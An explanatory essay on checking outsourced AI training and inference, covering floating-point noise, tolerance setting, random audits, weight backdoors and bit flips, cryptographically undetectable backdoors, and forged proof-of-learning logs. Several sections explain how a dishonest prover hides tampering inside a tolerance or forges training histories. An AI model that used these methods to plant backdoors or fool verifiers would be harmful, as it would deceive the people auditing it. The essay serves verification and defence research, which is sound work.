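# How much protection tighter numerical tolerances give against model tampering

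## Why checks on AI computations accept small differences

Much of the world's AI work runs on machines that its users do not control. A business rents a language model from a cloud provider, or pays the provider to fine-tune one (continue its training on the business's own data), and sees only the results. Some researchers on AI governance consider a harder case, in which rival states agree to limit AI development and each must convince the other that its data centres ran only the work it declared. In both cases, one party (the prover) ran a computation, and another (the verifier) wants to know whether the prover's account of it is true. The prover might have served a cheaper model, skipped some of the training, or planted hidden behaviour.

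The most direct check is for the verifier to rerun all or a sample of the computation and compare the numbers with the prover's. For most software, an honest prover's results would match exactly. But neural networks on modern hardware often give slightly different numbers when the setup changes, so many verification schemes accept differences up to a limit, called the tolerance. A dishonest prover can then try to hide a deliberate change within the tolerance. The obvious remedy is to shrink the tolerance, and how much protection that gives depends first on where the differences come from.

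### Why honest runs disagree

Computers store most non-integer numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit version, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Around one hundred million, neighbouring float32 values lie 8 apart, so 100,000,001 has no representation of its own and rounds to 100,000,000. Now take the same three numbers in two orders:

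(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative. The computer rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

Numerical analysts measure the coarseness of a number format by its unit roundoff u, the largest relative error that one rounding can introduce. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard model, in which the computed result of one operation equals the exact result times (1 + δ), with δ no larger than u in size. For float32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, u is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%, which is 65,536 times coarser. In the example above, the first rounding introduces an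 error of only one part in a hundred million, well within float32's limit, but the subtraction then removes the large number and leaves the rounding error as the entire answer. Over n operations, the worst-case error grows roughly in proportion to n. If the individual errors behave like random ones that average to zero, the error grows only with the square root of n.

A neural network consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) computes each sum by splitting it among many units and then combining the partial results. The total depends on the order in which the hardware combines these partial results, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes for image generators. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) added 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 in a 16-bit format on two NVIDIA GPUs. The true answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0, though neither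 chip malfunctioned.

A single device usually gives the same result each time, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two GPU architectures may use different routines for the same multiplication. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging neural networks, does not record the order of operations, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Servers process requests in batches, so the number of other customers using a server can also change the order of a sum. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through one large model, with random sampling switched off, gave 80 different outputs.

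The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two broad ways to handle differences between runs of the same computation. One is to force or reproduce the exact order of operations, so that the results match bit for bit. The other is to leave the hardware as it is and define how much the results may differ.

### Tolerance, noise floor and headroom

Anyone who checks a computation by allowing small differences needs to know how much honest runs differ, which is called the noise floor. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran one 1,134-token prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on each of seven NVIDIA GPU products and measured the distance between the resulting activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes before its output). The distance was exactly zero between repeats on the same product and between products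 that share an architecture, such as the H100 and the H200. Across architectures it ranged from 0.450 to 0.576.

A verifier accepts differences below its tolerance and rejects those above it. In Cankaya's honest runs, the differences were either zero or between 0.450 and 0.576. With a tolerance of 0.5, a verifier with an H100 rejects an honest prover with an A100, because their difference is 0.526. Retrying doesn't help, since the same two machines give the same difference every time. With a tolerance of 0.6, every honest pair in the experiment passes. But a prover whose GPU matches the verifier's has an honest difference of zero, so it has headroom of 0.6, meaning it can make deliberate changes of up to that size without failing.

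Headroom can therefore be larger than the gap between the noise floor and the tolerance. A prover who can predict the verifier's numbers can use the whole tolerance, and natural noise uses up part of it only if it happens to add to the difference the prover introduces.

In practice the honest and the dishonest differences may overlap, so two error rates describe a check: the share of honest runs that it rejects, and the share of tampered runs that it misses. Moving the mark left lowers the miss rate and raises the rate of false rejections. Karvonen and colleagues treat the choice as a statistical test, in which the verifier collects scores from setups known to be honest and flags a batch of results only if its score falls outside what those setups produce. (Other schemes derive a limit from the rules of floating-point arithmetic instead.)

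The noise floor depends on which setups the verifier accepts as honest and on the number format. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled several kinds of GPU, one of their three models became too noisy for their standard score to reveal that the prover had raised the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, from 1.0 to 1.1. With matched hardware, the same change was detectable within a few thousand tokens. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recomputing activations in float32 rather than bfloat16 cut honest errors by three to four orders of magnitude, somewhat less than the ratio of the two unit roundoffs would suggest. A verifier can therefore often gain more by lowering the noise floor than by tightening the tolerance to match it.

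### Where a tolerance can sit

How much a difference of 0.01 matters depends on which quantity the check compares. Verification schemes compare numbers at four main points, and the same tampering can cause a large difference at one point and no visible difference at another.

To check training, the verifier can start from a saved copy of the model, repeat some training steps and compare the resulting weights (the model's stored numbers). This works only for short stretches of training, because rounding errors carry over from each step to the next. Jin and colleagues found that the error grew with the number of layers and steps the verifier recomputed at a time. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work in which changing one bit in a model's starting weights produced a vastly different final model.

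When a finished model answers a request, the verifier can compare activations after each layer or after each operation. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares them after each operation and reports typical differences between GPUs of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Activations are detailed but numerous, so schemes tend to hash or compress them. The verifier can also compare logits, the scores that the model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at the end of the computation. Logits are easy to compare because they reflect the entire computation in one list, but an early change and a late one may look the same in them.

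Finally, the verifier can compare the tokens themselves, which the prover has to hand over anyway. Karvonen and colleagues report that more than 98% of tokens match exactly when both parties use the same random seed. Where they differ, the verifier can measure how far the prover's token scored below the one it expected. This check is coarse, because a slightly altered model still picks the same token most of the time. Comparing activations is more sensitive, but it doesn't show that the model chose the text. A prover could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit activations that match perfectly.

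Stored weights need no tolerance because the verifier only has to check that two files are identical, which involves no recomputation and so no rounding. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the prover publishes the hash of the weights in advance, the verifier can detect any later edit, however small. Yao and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which hashes pieces of the model and then combines those hashes until one remains, so that a verifier can check one piece without fetching the rest. In their threat model, the prover can still tamper with activations during a run, but not with the weights.

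Hashing the weights of a fixed model takes one pass over the file. Hashing adds substantial time only when the prover must also hash the activations and other intermediate results of every training step. Jin and colleagues' system does this, and it added between 11% and 36% to the training time of two language models, most of it from hashing.

A commitment cannot reveal a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger) that the prover inserted before publishing the hash. It also does not prove that the prover used the committed weights to answer a request. To check that, the verifier has to rerun some of the computation, which again requires a tolerance for small numerical differences.

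### Random audits and the cost of a miss

Repeating everything would double the bill, so verifiers sample. Suppose a share p of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − p, and all k are honest with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of detection hardly depends on the total number of records, provided that total is much larger than the number the verifier checks. In Cankaya's example, the prover falsifies 0.1% of its records and the verifier checks 3,200, which gives about a 96% chance of detection whether the prover handled a million requests or a trillion. For this to work, the prover must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

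The formula assumes that the verifier recognises a false record on sight. With a tolerance it may not. If the check misses a share m of the tampered records that it examines, and the misses are independent of one another, only p(1 − m) of all records are both false and visibly so, and the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − m))ᵏ

With Cankaya's numbers, a miss rate of 50% lowers detection from 96% to about 80%, and a miss rate of 90% lowers it to 27%. Ten times as many audits would restore detection to 96% in the second case, but no number of audits can make up for a miss rate of 100%. A prover who knows the tolerance and can roughly predict what the verifier will compute may be able to reach that rate by sending only changes that fit within the tolerance. A check's miss rate for accidental faults can therefore be a poor guide to its miss rate against an opponent.

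If the check wrongly rejects one honest record in a thousand, 3,200 audits of an honest prover will produce about three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is again 96%. A verifier who treated a single alarm as proof of cheating could not tell this prover from the cheat. Setting the tolerance so tight that ordinary numerical noise causes rejections therefore weakens the audit and loses the goodwill of honest provers.

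### Two views of a tighter tolerance

One view is that shrinking the tolerance excludes little, because harmful changes can be tiny. Honest provers have to pass, so the tolerance cannot go below the noise floor, the size of the differences that honest runs produce. If a harmful change is smaller than that, tightening the tolerance from ten times the floor to twice the floor does not stop it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) supports the premise that harmful changes can be tiny, with exact formulas for the smallest change to a network's weights that moves its output by a chosen amount. A commitment to the weights would expose such an edit to a finished model, so the result bears mainly on training, where the weights are new. For activations, Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* that passing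 a small tolerance at every layer does not in general guarantee an output near the true one. Badash and colleagues object more cautiously that nobody has shown that the differences usually accepted as small enough are harmless when someone chooses them on purpose.

Others accept all this but argue that most cheating is not tiny. A provider who wants to save money has to do much less computation, which leaves large traces. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably spot a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from 300 tokens of output. Against attackers who do aim for small changes, Yao and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for activation changes within tolerances measured on honest runs, and it never altered a model's answer. The models in those tests were ordinary, whereas Zamir's proof uses a network that the attacker has specially built, so much of the disagreement depends on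 who made the model.

For any particular scheme, a verifier can try to compare the smallest harmful change with the noise floor at the point where the check is made. If the harmful change is clearly larger, a tolerance set between the two excludes the attack.

The second benefit of a tighter tolerance is that the remaining attacks become harder. To stay within it, a prover has to search for a change that is both small and effective instead of simply swapping the model. Jin and colleagues note that this means solving an optimisation problem for each request while the customer waits. They call this a practical obstacle and not a security guarantee, which seems right, since faster hardware or a patient customer would remove the obstacle.

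The third is the loss of plausible deniability, the prover's ability to blame a deliberate difference on ordinary numerical noise. Cankaya is concerned about a prover who adds undeclared work to a batch of declared work. When Cankaya compared runs on two generations of GPU, changing the batch size moved the results by 1.08 times the ordinary difference between the chips, so a prover whose results didn't match could plausibly blame the hardware. If the prover has to declare the GPU type, software versions and batch size in advance, honest results match exactly for most current inference software. A mismatch then means that some part of the declaration was false, even if the verifier cannot show that the difference caused harm.

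## Backdoors and bit flips: how small a harmful change can be

The argument that tighter tolerances exclude little holds only if harmful changes can be tiny, which depends on how the verifier measures size. Comparing the prover's weights with a reference gives one difference per weight, often millions for a single tensor (the array of numbers that holds one layer's weights), so the verifier needs a rule for judging them together.

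Two tolerance rules are common. A per-element tolerance limits the largest single difference, called the max norm. A whole-tensor tolerance limits the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and verifiers usually express it as a percentage of the reference tensor's norm. Some rules are finer, such as the one from Yao and colleagues, which caps several percentiles of each operation's absolute and relative error. One of the two simple rules can accept a change that the other rejects.

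### One flipped bit

A float32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent bits store the power of two with 127 added to it. A weight of 0.01 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so its exponent bits store 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111000, or 248, which raises the power from −7 to 121 and the weight to about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Any per-element tolerance catches this change, and so does any whole-tensor tolerance, because this one weight is far larger than all the others combined.

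The second example uses int8, a format that stores each weight as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, write out the usual encoding:

q = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + b₀

Here b₇ is the sign bit. Flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps, so a weight of 30 becomes −98. Their conversion to int8 puts the largest weight of each tensor at 127 steps, so flipping a sign bit always moves a weight by slightly more than the size of that largest weight.

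Suppose the tensor has 10 million weights with a typical (root-mean-square) size of 30 steps. Its norm is 30 × √10,000,000, or about 94,900 steps. The flip changes one weight by 128 steps, about 0.13% of the norm, so a whole-tensor tolerance of 1% accepts it. That tolerance accepts up to 54 such flips at once, because differences in separate weights add up as squares. A per-element tolerance rejects even a single flip, even if it allows differences of 100 steps. The whole-tensor check accepts more flips in larger tensors, since the norm grows with the square root of the number of weights while each flip stays at 128 steps.

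In published experiments on language models, including *SBFA* (2025) and the earlier work that *TFL* (2026) summarises, flipping one bit has ruined a model's accuracy, and flipping fewer than 25 has bypassed its safety training. Wang and colleagues found, however, that the damage varies widely between models. A hash of the stored weights does not detect a bit flipped later in a running machine's memory.

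### Many small changes

Other attacks change almost every weight, but only slightly. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) retrained image classifiers to label any image with a small blank patch in one corner as a dog, while otherwise matching the original model. After each step they pulled every weight back to within a fixed distance ε of its original value, so the attack always stayed within a per-element tolerance. The table shows the results for three networks of 20, 32 and 56 layers. Both measures of change are relative to the same norm of the original weights.

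| Network | Limit ε per weight | Patched images labelled "dog" | Change in max norm | Change in Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 18.1% | 0.09% | 1.76% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 90.6% | 0.23% | 4.20% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.002 | 36.8% | 0.11% | 2.24% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.005 | 99.4% | 0.27% | 4.80% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 75.4% | 0.09% | 2.90% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 99.9% | 0.22% | 5.65% |

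Every one of these models would pass a 1% limit on the max norm and fail a 1% limit on the Euclidean norm. The int8 sign flip would fail the first and pass the second. Applying both limits would catch both kinds of change and take almost no extra computation, since one pass over the differences gives both norms.

The table also shows that cutting the tolerance ε from 0.005 to 0.002 nearly disabled the backdoor in the smallest network, where chance alone would give a 10% success rate. The tighter limit did little to make the attack more visible, because that network's accuracy on ordinary images, originally 91.5%, was 87.3% at the looser limit and 86.8% at the tighter one. In the deepest network, the backdoor still worked three times out of four.

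There is a simple reason to expect larger networks to be more exposed. To a first approximation, changing each weight i by a small amount δᵢ shifts an output by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the output's sensitivity to that weight. If the tolerance limits every δᵢ to ε, an attacker can shift the output by as much as

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

This total grows with the number of weights n unless the individual sensitivities shrink enough to compensate, so a per-element tolerance that protects a small network may be too loose for a large one.

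Attackers can also keep the number of changed weights small. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), direct edits to three models changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the parameters, while inserting backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 97% to 99.8%. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a backdoored version of Phi-2, a small language model, whose weights differed little overall from the reference, apart from one very large outlier. Such a model could easily pass a whole-tensor limit but would fail a per-element limit.

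None of these norms measures harm. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites evidence that the size of a weight difference is uncorrelated with its causal importance, even though the difference can reveal what the trigger is. A tolerance on weights is therefore best understood as a limit on what the prover may change without explanation. Jin and colleagues found that in bfloat16, some deliberate changes are no larger than the error an honest prover would produce.

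### Backdoors that testing cannot find

All these changes show up in the model's behaviour if the tester happens to try the right input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker can make that input impossible to find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of the application's least significant bits, such as the last bits of the loan amount, without the bank noticing.

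Their first construction uses a digital signature, which software companies use to mark updates as genuine. The signer uses a secret key to produce a short string (the signature) for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature fits its message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

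The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as that message's signature. The altered model returns the original model's answer unless the signature is valid, in which case it returns whatever the attacker wants. To trigger the backdoor, the holder of the secret key signs the first part of an input and writes the signature over the second.

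Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the two models give identical outputs on them. A verifier who tests the altered model on sampled inputs finds no difference at any tolerance, even zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate these functions quickly but cannot feasibly invert them, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, they prove that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can tell apart by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. With the signature construction, even someone who has the altered model's full weights cannot feasibly find a single input on which it disagrees with the original, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

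However, the signature check itself is visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it there, and they describe versions in which it is a shallow extra network. A verifier with a hash of the original model will find that the altered model doesn't match. Rerunning requests on the original model also works if the verifier picks a request in which the attacker used the backdoor. If one request in a million uses the backdoor and the verifier audits 3,200, the chance of picking one is about 0.3%. Tighter tolerances can't raise this chance, because it depends on which requests the verifier samples.

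The theorem therefore means that tests of a model's behaviour cannot reveal the backdoor, but comparing the weights, or the full computation, with a reference that the verifier committed to and trusts could still reveal it. The bank never had such a reference. Without one, even reading the weights gives weaker evidence. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, which can work without a reference, labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", as it did all 17 clean models.

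### Backdoors in the starting randomness

If a verifier without a trusted model repeats the training on the same data and gets a bit-exact match, the model can still contain a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction shows. Training usually starts from random weights. In this construction, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the starting weights, which look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then changes the model's answer.

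This guarantee is stronger than the one for signatures, because no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. For one, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption also used in post-quantum cryptography. For the other, they assume that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard.

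If the verifier repeats the training with the trainer's random numbers, it reproduces the backdoor bit for bit, so the result passes even at a tolerance of zero. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers draw them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest.

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks of many layers. The first layer of their networks multiplies an input x, a list of n integers, by a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Normally the trainer would just draw A at random. The dishonest trainer first picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost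 zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so adding z to an input leaves the model's output almost unchanged. This is the reverse of the loan example. The holder of the key can make two different inputs look the same to the model, which would let an altered image pass for the original.

The paper strengthens the earlier result in two ways besides depth. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no efficient test can find their backdoor, but a slow one might. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, without assuming that any problem is hard, that no test can tell their backdoored models from honest ones by more than a margin of roughly √(m/n), however much computing power it uses. They also prove, assuming that lattice problems are hard, that nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those the key holder can find. They note that in the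 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can do better than the key holder.

In tests on matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the secret z gave an Az of size 2 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms run without the secret got the size down to between 0.03 and 0.13.

The conditions are restrictive. The first layer must stay frozen during training, the inputs must be integers in a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances by more than fixed factors. An ordinary classifier with ten outputs breaks the last condition because it reduces its data to too few numbers. The demonstration network had m = 256 and n = 784, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the formula guarantees little secrecy at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates for concrete sizes to future work. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026)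 applies the approach to modern pre-trained image classifiers, including transformers, but its evidence that defenders cannot remove the backdoor is experimental.

The construction can also be used to estimate how much tolerance on the starting weights is too much. Suppose the two parties draw A jointly and the verifier then accepts small deviations from it. The prover can choose any z and subtract from each row its component along z. Since the entries of A have a typical size of 1, a row's product with z is typically about √n, and spreading the correction over n entries changes each by about 1/√n. For n = 784, the change is about 3.6%, both for a typical entry and for the whole matrix in the Euclidean norm. For n = 1,000,000, it is 0.1%. The harmful change gets smaller as the input gets longer, so no fixed percentage excludes it for every network.

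A tolerance far below 1/√n would be enough, but the verifier has no reason to allow any difference in the random starting numbers. Generating them from an agreed seed involves no long sums, so honest parties who use the same generator can match exactly. That match doesn't verify the rest of the training, where rounding differences return.

It also doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is outside the input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), rounding differences between machines activate the hidden behaviour.

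### A check that assumes the models behave differently

Some schemes check only a small random part of each computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for finished models. The verifier already holds a commitment to the weights, and the prover commits to every activation of a run. The verifier then picks one number in the output at random and checks that it follows from the committed weights and the claimed activations one layer earlier. It picks one of those activations at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

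For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, a system that proves every step cryptographically, took 388 seconds.

The guarantee is weaker, however, and depends on an assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation. A trace is the full list of activations from one run. Trace separation means that if two models give sufficiently different outputs for the same query, their traces also differ by at least a set amount, except with a small probability ε₁. If the random check misses a difference of that size with probability at most ε₂, then a prover who runs a different model goes undetected with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

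The guarantee thus applies only to models that are functionally dissimilar to the original. That suits a provider who secretly serves a cheaper model, the case Anchuri and colleagues have most in mind. It doesn't cover a backdoored model that agrees with the original on ordinary requests. The check might still catch such a model, since different weights usually produce different activations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

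The experiments mostly test the assumption on models that behave differently. Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differed by 5.2% on average in the Euclidean norm. The backdoor in the experiments by Garg and colleagues changed ResNet-56 by about as much. The average difference in activations between the two Llama versions ranged from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, so a verifier who allowed differences of 0.1 would detect the substitution only in later layers.

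They also let an attacker forge activations for a small three-layer network and measured how often the forgeries stayed within various tolerances. At a tolerance of 0.308, the pass rate averaged over the neurons the check visited was 100%. At 0.0046 it was only 2.5% in the first layer, where forging was hardest, and at 0.000067 it was zero in every layer. Tightening the tolerance greatly increased protection in this case.

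A tighter tolerance doesn't help against a prover who alters a single activation, however drastically, and computes everything after it correctly. Only that step is incorrect, and a random path passes through it with probability 1/N if the layer has N neurons. With 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 13,000 independent paths for a 96% chance of detection.

Anchuri and colleagues expect attackers to exploit the rounding errors in quantized models, which store numbers in coarse formats such as int8, and they leave the security of their scheme for those models to future work. They say that proving security would require a formal guarantee of trace separation, which no existing theorem provides. For language models, protection against a prover who may forge both the output and the activations remains an open problem.

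## Proof-of-learning: a tolerance on training steps

A tolerance is hardest to avoid in training, because every step produces new weights that nobody could have hashed in advance. Much of the work on checking training by re-execution goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). Its scheme was designed to let a model's owner prove they trained it if someone steals the model and claims to have done so. The scheme also lets a company that spreads training over outside workers check that they did their share.

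### The 2021 protocol

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the trainer takes a small batch of examples, computes how the model's error on them changes with each weight (the gradient), and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

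While training, the prover saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps. It also logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp so a thief can't later submit it as their own.

The verifier starts with the initial weights. Training from scratch begins with random numbers from a known distribution, and a statistical test shows whether the logged weights fit it. (A prover who started from an existing model needs a proof for that model too.) The verifier then loads a logged checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps with the same data and settings, and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, W′_{t+k}. It accepts the segment if

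d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d is a distance such as the Euclidean norm of the difference, and δ is the tolerance. To save computation, the verifier checks only the Q largest weight changes in each epoch, on the theory that a forged log contains large jumps.

Jia and colleagues set δ above the largest error measured in honest retraining and below the reference distance. The reference distance is a measure of how far apart two models end up when independent parties train them on the same data from different random starts. Errors are expressed as fractions of this distance, so an error of 1 means that two models are no closer than independently trained ones.

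The test used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. Repeating one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of 0.955. The software's deterministic mode reduced that to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. So the verifier has to repeat training in short segments.

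The protocol guarantees only that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training the model, which is weak protection against tampering. A prover who trains on poisoned data and logs it truthfully will pass, since every step reproduces. A prover could also use a second training run's worth of computation to hide a change inside δ without violating the guarantee. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*: no prover with a feasible amount of computation should be able to pass off one training dataset as another.

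### A forgery that tighter settings stopped

Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon forged logs with less computation than training takes (*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). Their attacker has the stolen weights and some training data. It draws starting weights from the correct distribution, then rearranges them so that the largest is where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest is where it has its second largest, and so on. The rearranged weights still have the correct distribution but are much closer to the stolen weights.

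The attacker fills the remaining gap with evenly spaced fake checkpoints, each within δ of the next. The verifier retrains from these checkpoints on the logged data, so the attacker alters the training images until they produce almost no gradient. These edits to the images are too small for a person to see. Retraining then barely changes the weights, so they stay within δ of the next fake checkpoint.

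Zhang and colleagues tried this on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ResNet-18 with ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, always with k = 100. With too few fake steps, the gaps between checkpoints were too wide, and with too many, the forgery took more work than training. The fastest version of the attack worked with 1,000 to 6,000 fake steps on CIFAR-10, 1,500 to 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 500 to 18,000 on ImageNet. Within those ranges, the forged logs had smaller errors than honest ones, so a verifier who kept k = 100 couldn't reject them by lowering δ without rejecting honest provers first.

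Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the protocol's inventors, replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the attack depended on loose settings. On CIFAR-100 it had used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which they interpret as letting the model differ by 10% after 100 steps. When they cut both numbers tenfold, the search for suitable images no longer converged. Training software adds small constants to some calculations to keep them stable, so even an image that the model classifies perfectly produces some gradient, and the attacker can't shrink the update indefinitely by altering images.

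Cutting k mattered as much as cutting δ, because the shorter segment lowered the noise floor and made the smaller tolerance usable. As Fang and colleagues point out, the verifier should choose k, and it can insist on a small value.

### A forgery that passes any fixed tolerance

The same paper describes an attack that still works after this kind of tightening. The attacker again places checkpoints along a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones, but does not alter the images and logs a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier retrains, the weights barely move, even if the logged data is random, and they end up less than δ from the next checkpoint.

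Call the logged change in weights g = W_{t+k} − W_t and the verifier's recomputed change g′ = W′_{t+k} − W_t. The verifier tests whether ‖g − g′‖ is at most δ, and by the triangle inequality

‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖

Any two changes shorter than δ/2 therefore pass, even if they point in opposite directions. The attacker shortens g′ by lowering the learning rate and shortens g by adding checkpoints. If the verifier halves δ, the attacker needs twice as many checkpoints.

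Fang and colleagues estimate that the attack needs about as much computation per checkpoint as one forward run of the model. An honest segment of 100 steps needs about 300 times as much, since each step takes one forward run and a backward run that needs twice the computation. They tested the attack on the two CIFAR networks with δ = 0.008 and a verifier who checked every segment. The errors stayed far below δ throughout, and on CIFAR-100 they were more than ten times smaller than those of the earlier attack.

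A verifier who reads the log will notice the tiny learning rate and could reject it. But honest trainers also lower the learning rate, often sharply towards the end of a run, so the verifier would need a rule for which values to allow. The attack also works for any final weights, so a prover could use it to produce a clean-looking history for a backdoored model.

A verifier that chooses which segments to check by their size can also be fooled, whatever the value of δ. In an attack by Fang and colleagues, the prover computed five genuine segments per epoch with a large learning rate and forged the rest with smaller changes. A verifier that checked the five largest changes always picked the genuine ones. If the verifier instead picks segments at random after the prover has committed to the log, the prover can't control which ones are checked.

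### Tolerances that scale with the update

Fang and colleagues' repair is to replace the fixed δ with

α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

so that the tolerance shrinks along with the change it applies to. If the attacker declares a learning rate near zero, g′ is almost zero and so is the tolerance, while the difference between g and g′ is almost the whole of g. Matching the two lengths doesn't help much either, because the directions must also agree. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and in a space with that many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. For perpendicular changes, the difference has length √(‖g‖² + ‖g′‖²), which is longer than either.

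With α = 1, the new rule rejected the image-altering attack and the near-zero learning rate on both datasets. To check that it didn't reject honest trainers who take small steps, Fang and colleagues trained a model with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, and it passed in all five runs.

They also prove that for any chosen angle, some α keeps g and g′ within that angle of each other. By elementary geometry, the largest angle θ that the rule accepts satisfies sin(θ/2) = α/2, so θ is 60° for α = 1 and about 5.7° for α = 0.1. At α = 1, a prover's update can differ from the recomputed one by almost the full length of the update. This tolerance is tight enough to catch someone who did no training, but very loose against someone who trained properly and then added a little extra. A smaller α would help, but it must be large enough to accept the noise in honest training.

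How far the verifier can tighten the tolerance depends on two thresholds, which Fang and colleagues prove exist for any single training step. The first is the smallest threshold that accepts enough honest updates, for example 99%. The second is the largest threshold that accepts few enough forged updates, for example at most 1%. If the second is at least as large as the first, the verifier should use the first. Otherwise, no threshold meets both requirements, and the verifier has to relax one of them or reduce the noise.

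The proofs don't give a way to calculate either number, and both depend on the hardware, the software and the state of the model at that step. Fang and colleagues therefore don't claim that their repair is optimal, and they leave open whether an attacker could get past the optimal rule. The second proof also relies on forged updates being random draws from some smooth distribution. If a prover can aim every forgery just inside the threshold, that assumption fails and no positive threshold reaches the 1% target.

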